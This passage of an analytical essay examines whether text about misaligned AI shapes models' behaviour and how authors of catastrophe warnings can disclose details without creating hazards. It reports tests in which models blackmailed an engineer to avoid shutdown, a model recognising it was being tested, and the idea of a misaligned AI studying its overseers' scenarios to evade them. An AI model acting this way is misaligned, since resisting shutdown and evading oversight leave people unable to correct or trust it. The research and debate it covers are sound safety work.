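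These results show that text about AI can change a model's choices. They are weaker evidence of what a leading commercial model would do. The test recorded which of two described actions a model picked, and the models were too weak for long tasks in which they could have acted on a choice. They were also far smaller than leading models, and the researchers trained each version only once, so chance differences between training runs could account for some of the smaller gaps. The models' post-training was simple by commercial standards, and its safety examples mostly covered toxic requests and misuse by people rather than AIs that deceive or seek power.

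### How much one scenario weighs

Before this study appeared, the AI Futures Project had answered the charge that its scenario, *AI 2027*, might help to create the AI it describes. *We aren't worried about misalignment as self-fulfilling prophecy* argues first that post-training matters much more than pretraining. It points out that Claude behaves like the assistant Anthropic trained it to be, not like the Terminator. Claude even seems to share the company's interest in animal rights, an interest that most internet text doesn't express.

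It also cites an earlier Anthropic experiment in which a model trained on fake documents about Claude cheating at its tasks became more likely to cheat. Even simple post-training aimed at behaviour removed almost all of that effect. Tice and colleagues' results support the argument in the case of bad stories, whose extra harm mostly disappeared after post-training. But they weaken the general claim that post-training determines how a model behaves, because four models with identical post-training still ended up different.

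The next argument is that any one text is a negligible share of a model's training data. A 50,000-word scenario is roughly 67,000 tokens. Tice and colleagues added about 80,000 times as much text about misaligned AIs, or 5.5 billion tokens, which was about 1% of a 550-billion-token total. This raised the rate of misaligned choices by six percentage points on the questions the text covered and did not raise it on the others. Leading companies train on trillions of tokens, so a single scenario would be an even smaller share of their data.

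A large body of such writing can affect a model even when no single piece does. The filter removed roughly 50 billion tokens, equivalent to about 750,000 scenarios, and the rate of misaligned choices on the article questions fell from 45% to 31%. The filter also removed neutral discussion of AI, so the drop can't be attributed to catastrophe stories alone.

Length is also an imperfect guide to influence. Other people quote and summarise a famous scenario, although even a hundred complete copies would amount to only about a thousandth of the text that Tice and colleagues added. They also found that documents affected the models more when added near the end of pretraining, and they leave open whether the effect depends on the documents' share of the data or their absolute number. If the absolute number matters, a larger body of text would dilute a scenario less than the arithmetic suggests.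 The AI Futures Project concedes in a footnote that if its story proved eerily accurate, a future AI might identify with the AI in that story rather than with a film robot.

The reply's third argument is that if the problem is real, developers should clean their data. Tice and colleagues' results support this, since filtering worked and lowered the average score on tests of general ability by only about one percentage point. Filtering is also far more practical than silence, because a few companies could do it, whereas silence would require thousands of researchers, journalists and novelists to stop writing about dangerous AIs and would still leave the existing books and films in the training data. Turner agrees, and after an exchange with Kokotajlo added a warning to the essay: "Intervene on AI training, not on human conversations." But Turner also told Kokotajlo that if the effect is strong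 and most companies do nothing about it, public discussion does do some harm.

Finally, the AI Futures Project argues that a self-fulfilling effect would be good news, because developers could use stories about kind AIs to make models better. This is the part that Tice and colleagues support most strongly, but their successful documents directly described how an AI behaves in a dangerous situation. Fiction, such as *Huckleberry Finn* rewritten with a steadfast AI companion, worked much less well. They suggest this is because most of a novel is plot, scenery and other characters. If that also applies to stories about bad AIs, a long thriller may teach a model less than a short essay that lists the ways AIs will betray people.

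### Fiction in Claude's training

Anthropic has had more success with fiction. In 2025 it published tests in which models from several companies, placed in an invented office, sometimes blackmailed an engineer to avoid being shut down. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) concluded that post-training had not prepared Claude for situations in which it used tools and acted on its own, so it fell back on what it had learned about AIs in pretraining, probably from science fiction. In a related test, Claude Sonnet 4 behaved worse when the scenario gave the AI a name other than Claude, as one would expect if the good behaviour was partly tied to the character Anthropic had trained.

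A model showed significantly less misaligned behaviour after training on 14 million tokens of invented stories in which an AI follows the principles Anthropic has written for Claude, although the stories were not about blackmail. A larger training set combining stories with other documents about those principles cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. In a separate experiment, the benefits of training on documents about Claude's principles lasted through further training with rewards.

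It is unclear why fiction worked here but failed for Tice and colleagues. Anthropic used larger models, and its stories often described the AI's reasons for acting well, which a rewritten *Huckleberry Finn* may not do.

Anthropic went further on social media, saying it believed the blackmail originally came from internet text portraying AI as evil. *Anthropic's focus on hyperstition*, a 2026 post on LessWrong, objects that the experiments don't establish this. "Hyperstition" here means the idea that writing about misaligned AI helps bring it about. In the discussion below the post, its author suggests that the model may instead have copied stories of humans blackmailing each other, or that training with rewards may have given it a weak drive for power. Training on many good stories could have overcome either influence.

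This objection is right, because a remedy can work without showing what caused the problem. A better test would train an otherwise identical model on data with only the stories about evil AIs removed. Tice and colleagues came close to this, but they used a much broader filter and much smaller models. Another of Anthropic's results supports the AI Futures Project's view of post-training. Training on just 3 million tokens of conversations in which Claude gives users thoughtful ethical advice reduced misbehaviour about as much as training on a far larger set of examples resembling the evaluation. Post-training can evidently override a bad starting point when it includes the right material.

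### Plans and character

Others dismiss the worry that these scenarios influence models because a superhuman AI "would not need us for inspiration", as *Anthropic’s focus on hyperstition* puts it. Almost any goal is easier to reach with more power and without being switched off, so a sufficiently intelligent AI would work that out for itself. It could also devise better takeover plans than any human author, and most of the plans humans write are unrealistic anyway.

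This is a good answer to the fear that a scenario supplies a plan, at least for an AI that is far more capable than people, but it is less convincing for weaker systems. Transformer reports that in some tests Claude Sonnet 4.5 said more than 80% of the time that it was being tested, while its predecessor inferred this less than 10% of the time. Redwood Research, an AI safety nonprofit, thought exposure to similar tests during training was the likely cause. Redwood's Alek Westover argues for removing discussion of security measures from training data, because an AI that has to work them out for itself is more likely to make a mistake and get caught.

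The argument does not answer the worry about character, which concerns what a model is inclined to do rather than what it knows. In the comments on the 2025 essay, Turner argues that the danger is that training an AI on statements such as "AI deceives" makes it more inclined to deceive. In Turner's view, it doesn't matter that a clever AI will eventually learn that deception exists.

People disagree about whether this inclination will matter more or less as AI improves. Raemon, another commenter, expects it to matter mainly for the first slightly superhuman systems, since more capable ones would rediscover deception whatever they had read. By contrast, *Alignment midtraining for animals* (2026) reports that Evan Hubinger of Anthropic thinks the problem may become far worse once models start to see themselves as superhuman AIs, because the superhuman AIs in their training text behave much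 worse than ordinary chatbots. Tice and colleagues' models were too small to show which view is right.

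## What withholding details costs in credibility, and ways to disclose in part

An author may leave details out of a warning for fear that they will help hostile readers, spur on companies racing to build AI, or end up in future training data, but this gives the people the warning is meant to persuade less to judge it by.

### How secrecy weakens a warning

Suppose the growers' society announces that it has found a way to ruin the pumpkin show, that the method is too dangerous to describe, and that members should pay for a night watchman. Members cannot check whether the method would work or how likely anyone is to try it. They also cannot tell whether a watchman would help, and he would not if the method is to forge a notice with the wrong date. Withholding the mechanism keeps readers from judging whether the proposed remedy addresses the danger, and the remedy is usually what the author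 wants them to support.

The society may also have made a mistake. Perhaps the secretary always telephones competitors the evening before the weigh-in, as any grower could have pointed out. A group that keeps a mechanism secret misses such corrections. Keeping one toxin's genetic sequence secret, for example, delayed the discovery that the toxin was less dangerous than it seemed. Insiders also have a reason to overrate their secrets if, as Kantrowitz argued, secrets confer status.

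A reader should judge the claim "we know but cannot say" by how likely groups with and without real knowledge are to make it. Suppose a reader thinks there is a 20% chance that a group has found a sound mechanism. If 90% of groups with a sound mechanism would keep it secret, and 90% of groups without one would pretend to be keeping a secret, the claim should leave the reader's estimate at 20%. In a more open field, where only 30% of groups with a sound mechanism would keep it secret and the rate of pretending is still 90%, the claim should lower the estimate to about 8%. A norm of secrecy therefore protects honest people from suspicion, but it also protects people who have nothing to disclose.

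People who work on biosecurity within effective altruism have made similar complaints about their own field. They say that senior members disagree about what counts as an infohazard, that newcomers learn to defer to conclusions without ever hearing the reasons for them, and that some newcomers consider only a short list of approved ideas, such as protective equipment.

The problem gets worse when outsiders have to pay. One critic calculated that powered respirators for 1% of the world's population would cost $40 billion, even at a low price of $500 each. They would last about five years. A government would want to know which pathogens justify the expense, and advocates withhold the kind of detail needed to answer. These complaints are mostly anecdotes, and they don't show that the field's conclusions are wrong. A grantmaker replied that much of the silence has more mundane causes, including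 that writing things up takes time and that people want to stay on good terms with donors.

### Why readers cannot interpret a vague warning

Even a sincere warning can be vague for reasons other than secrecy. The author may not know which path a catastrophe would take, just as a chess beginner can be sure of losing to a grandmaster without being able to predict the moves. Or the author may have a fairly clear mechanism in mind but be unable to explain it to someone without the right background. Secrecy, uncertainty and poor explanation can all lead to the same wording, but a reader should respond differently to each. If the author is keeping a secret, the reader can ask who has checked it. If the author is unsure of the path, the reader can ask why so many paths would end badly. If the author is struggling to explain, a better writer might help.

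In September 2026, Jacob Coxon, who had just resigned as a researcher at Anthropic, wrote on X that the people building AI sincerely believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. According to Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026), he added that executives and senior researchers choose sensible-sounding words for the press but express fear in private. Evan Hubinger of Anthropic publicly agreed. Coxon's post drew over 150 million views in two days, but Fortune (2026) complained that such posts leave the public anxious and unsure what to do next. Hubinger's agreement is evidence that the fear is sincere, but readers can't learn from it how AI would kill everyone.

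Coxon acknowledged this gap. *A look at AI doomsday scenarios* (2026), an Associated Press report of 23 September carried by ABC News, quotes him as writing that he needs to "work on" explaining exactly how AI would end humanity and that "it is very difficult to convey specific scenarios". He did not cite information hazards. The word "convey" suggests trouble with explaining, but someone who did not know how it would happen, or who was keeping it secret, might also use that word.

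In the same report, Juan Andrés Guerrero-Saade, a researcher at the cybersecurity firm SentinelOne and a member of OpenAI's Frontier Risk Council, dismissed doomsday arguments as "sci-fi" and said they help AI companies recruit certain kinds of people. This comment was about such arguments in general, not a reply to Coxon, but an author who doesn't explain how a catastrophe would happen has little to rebut it with.

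Readers can argue more usefully about more specific claims. ABC News describes a 2025 study by the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, which concluded that AI could not currently cause nuclear weapons to be used because command systems have strict safeguards. RAND added that this could change if AI became part of the chain of decisions. Readers can dispute that conclusion or watch for AI being added to the chain.

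*Where's the foom?*, a LessWrong post that predates *AI 2027*, asked for this kind of specificity about "foom", the forum's word for an AI improving itself so fast that humans lose control. Its author had looked for a simple, concrete model that governments, lawyers and insurers could use, but found mostly long arguments. The post's example of how to do it was the Manhattan Project, where physicists considered whether an atomic bomb might ignite the atmosphere before they tested one. At about the same time, the economist Tyler Cowen was asking for a refereed paper with a formal model.

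Commenters who replied cited secrecy, uncertainty and the difficulty of explaining. One compared the details to unpatched software flaws in the systems that civilisation depends on, and declined to list them. Others said that nobody could do the calculation, because there is no science of intelligence comparable to the theory of nuclear reactions that the physicists had. Another thought the case often has to be made in conversation, because different people get stuck at different points. A reader of that discussion could reasonably conclude either that somebody has a secret mechanism or that nobody has one.

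An author who withholds details can at least say why. If the author writes "I know of a specific mechanism and have shown it to these two specialists," an attacker learns only that the mechanism exists, which is sometimes a hazard but usually a small one, and readers can ask the specialists. An author without a specific mechanism in mind can write "I don't know how it would happen, but I think there are many ways," which people can also argue about.

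### What the public evidence on biology could support

Secrecy is the usual explanation for missing details in biology. In *The Reality of AI and Biorisk*, Peppin, Reuel and colleagues (2025) reviewed public research on the claims that chatbots help people plan biological attacks and that specialised AI tools help them create harmful agents. They concluded that the evidence did not support popular fears about the models of the time, and that many studies were speculative or unclear about their methods.

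The chatbot experiments show how much those methods matter. In an early one, three small groups of students with no scientific training used chatbots to plan an attack. The researchers reported alarming results but had no comparison group using only the internet. RAND (45 participants) and OpenAI (100 participants) made that comparison, and neither found a statistically significant advantage from the chatbot. Anthropic reported "minor uplift" from its Claude 3 model but did not give the number of participants or make clear whether the result was statistically significant. An outsider could not tell whether the reported uplift was an early sign of danger or due to chance.

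The experiments used models from 2023 and 2024, so they are poor evidence about current systems. Stephen Casper, who co-wrote the review, has since co-written the Belfer Center's warning about AI-enabled terrorism. The complaint about unclear methods holds up better now than the reassurance, because unpublished experiments are no easier to check when models are stronger.

### When proof would be the hazard

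Asking for public proof that a small group could cause a disaster can amount to asking for the hazard itself, because the most convincing proof would be a working method that others could follow. One commenter under *Where's the foom?* imagined publishing workable recipes for disaster until voters everywhere saw the need for safeguards, but rejected the idea as foolish.

Another participant replied that people rushing to build AI are better than politicians at thinking up such mechanisms, so secrecy mostly keeps the information from politicians. This is a good argument about self-improving AI, where expert developers are the people most able to use the information, but it is much weaker for biological attacks if the likely attackers are amateurs.

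Closed expert review can provide some of the missing checks. Specialists can read the full scenario, then say publicly whether the withheld step would work and whether the proposed defence would stop it. Suppose reviewers approve 90% of sound mechanisms and only 20% of unsound ones. If the reader began with a one in five estimate that the mechanism is sound, the reviewers' approval raises it to about 53%. This improvement depends on reviewers being willing to reject unsound mechanisms. If they approved 90% of those too, the reader's estimate would stay at one in five.

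Even good reviewers cannot fully check a model of catastrophic AI risk. Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, point out that nobody can test such a model against past catastrophes, because none has happened. Reviewers can look for inconsistencies and test single steps, for example by measuring how much an AI system helps novice hackers, but their estimate of the overall risk would still depend heavily on judgement.

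### Warning the people who can fix the problem

Computer security has a well-established compromise called coordinated disclosure. A researcher who finds a flaw in a program tells its maker privately, allows time for a repair, and then publishes. Publication lets other people check the finding. At the pumpkin show, the author would first tell the secretary about the forged notice. The secretary could print the date on every entry card and announce that it never changes. The author could then safely publish the whole story.

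Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, explain why this approach transfers poorly to AI. Software is unusually easy to defend, because makers can often write a patch within weeks, the patch removes the flaw completely, and automatic updates deliver it to users. Attackers are also fairly likely to find software flaws themselves, which reduces the value of secrecy.

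Other dangers are hard to fix even when the details are public. In 2003 a computer security researcher published a way to work out a building's master key from one ordinary key. Locksmiths called this irresponsible, since the only complete remedy was to replace the whole lock system. Some viruses are very hard to vaccinate against. Nuclear weapons are an even clearer case, because a blueprint for a uranium centrifuge does not help anyone defend against a nuclear attack.

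AI misuse often exploits social habits, which are also hard to patch. Criminals who used a synthetic voice to impersonate a chief executive on the telephone relied on people's habit of recognising each other by voice. Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively conclude that publishing AI research would make misuse worse overall in a significant fraction of cases, although they do not count publication's other benefits, such as scientific progress.

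They were writing about research outputs such as code and trained models, which help an attacker more than a scenario does, but scenarios raise the same problem of repairs. If a misuse scenario depends on a gap in one chatbot's safeguards, the author can publish once the company closes the gap. But no single organisation can fix a general weakness in public health, so the author of a scenario that depends on one may wait indefinitely. Takeover scenarios are harder still, because the "maker" is the AI company whose conduct the scenario criticises, and it may have no reliable repair to offer.

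### Redacted risk models

An author can also publish a scenario with its dangerous parts removed. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) assessed twelve companies' published plans for managing catastrophic risks against 65 criteria, one of which was that a company publish its risk models with potentially dangerous information redacted. Only Meta and xAI had published concrete scenarios or causal pathways in these plans, and no company gave the probability and severity scores for its risk models.

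The lack of public threat models can become a reason to ignore a danger. Cohere, where three of the Peppin paper's authors worked, omitted from its plan the risk of AI acting autonomously or copying itself. Stelling and colleagues quote its explanation that studies of such risks often lack clear threat models and transparent methods. More detailed public scenarios would make it easier to judge whether that omission is justified.

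However, publishing a scenario does not show that a company is prepared for it. xAI scored 5% for its measures to reduce risk, the lowest of the twelve companies. Stelling and colleagues assessed written commitments rather than conduct, so a company with strong private practices could score badly. They acknowledge that outsiders cannot distinguish such a company from one with weak practices without independent audits.

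Redaction also limits what a reader can conclude. Suppose a scenario has four steps, one of them redacted, and a reader thinks each visible step has a one in two chance of succeeding if the steps before it have. The reader can conclude only that the chance of the whole sequence succeeding is between zero and one in eight. Readers can therefore reject a redacted scenario because a visible step is weak, but they can't confirm that it would work, however strong the visible steps are. The missing step is also likely to be the one in dispute, since the hardest step is often the most hazardous to publish.

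### Restricted versions and restricted data

Tiered disclosure means giving vetted readers the details withheld from the public. Jackson and colleagues describe a workshop where 22 experts discussed how to model AI risks. Participants supported sharing broad findings widely but reserving detailed scenarios and numerical estimates for trusted technical bodies. Access could depend on a reader's security clearance or legal responsibilities. Participants also suggested that a model's structure, which shows how one event leads to another, may often be more useful than its exact numbers, which can be more sensitive.

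Companies may not want to supply the details, because reporting a danger before anyone has a defence could lead to lawsuits or damage their reputation. The participants therefore suggested legal protection for reports made in good faith. They also wanted an independent body to handle the information, like the aviation reporting system that NASA runs because companies hesitated to share data directly with regulators. They argued that an organisation that helps a company build a risk model should not later audit it.

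Somebody still has to choose the trusted readers. Jackson and colleagues warn that a small specialist body may be more effective but may struggle to win trust or get the information it needs, while a broader one may be more legitimate but slower to agree and more exposed to pressure. The public has to trust that body instead of the author, which helps little if the author's friends sit on it. The restricted version can also leak. If 50 people have it and each has an independent 1% chance of releasing it, the chance that at least one does is about 40%.

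Restricting access makes more sense for data than for a public warning, because a dataset's users are mostly specialists, while a warning often has to reach people with no credentials. Axios' *AI's big biosecurity blind spot* reported that in February 2026 more than 100 researchers endorsed a plan to govern some infectious disease data the way institutions handle sensitive health records. The plan would leave most biological data open and restrict only the small portion that could substantially help people misuse AI, for example by training a model to design dangerous viruses. Legitimate researchers would still have access, but nobody could download the restricted data anonymously.

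The plan cannot withdraw data that are already online. Even if a developer leaves them out of a model's training, someone else can add them later. Jassi Pannu of Johns Hopkins University, who co-wrote the plan, told Axios that there was no expert-backed guidance on which data pose meaningful risks. The plan also covers only data hazards, so it offers little help to an author who is worried about the idea itself.

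### Catastrophe stories for insurers

Carpenter and colleagues' "dark speculation" proposal would make far more detail public. An agency would repeatedly write detailed catastrophe stories, and insurance underwriters would estimate how likely and costly each one was. The agency would then publish both the stories and the revised estimates. Separating the writers from the underwriters helps check exaggeration, because an underwriter who did not invent a horrifying story is freer to judge that it will almost certainly never happen. Publication would let others look for errors and for points where someone could prevent the disaster.

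The paper opens with a real scenario from the US government's terrorism insurance programme, which asked insurers to estimate their losses if a car bomb spread radioactive material through part of an American city. The scenario specifies the exact place and time, the materials and their quantities, and the wind direction. This is evidence that a government has judged a very detailed attack scenario fit to publish.

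But most of those details help insurers work out which properties and workers the attack would affect, and do not explain how to obtain the radioactive material or build the bomb. An AI scenario could likewise describe the consequences precisely and the method vaguely.

That would not satisfy everyone who doubts the warning. The insurers could assume the explosion because the programme asked only about losses. Carpenter and colleagues also want underwriters to estimate the probability of each catastrophe, which depends on how hard it would be to cause. To judge that difficulty, underwriters may need the details that the government's scenario leaves out.

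Carpenter and colleagues concede that malicious actors might learn from the process or set up their own. They add that a misaligned AI could study what its overseers had imagined and choose something else, so some scenarios should stay private. They expect this secrecy to make scenarios harder to share and combine. It would also remove the public checking that makes the proposal attractive, probably from the most dangerous scenarios first.
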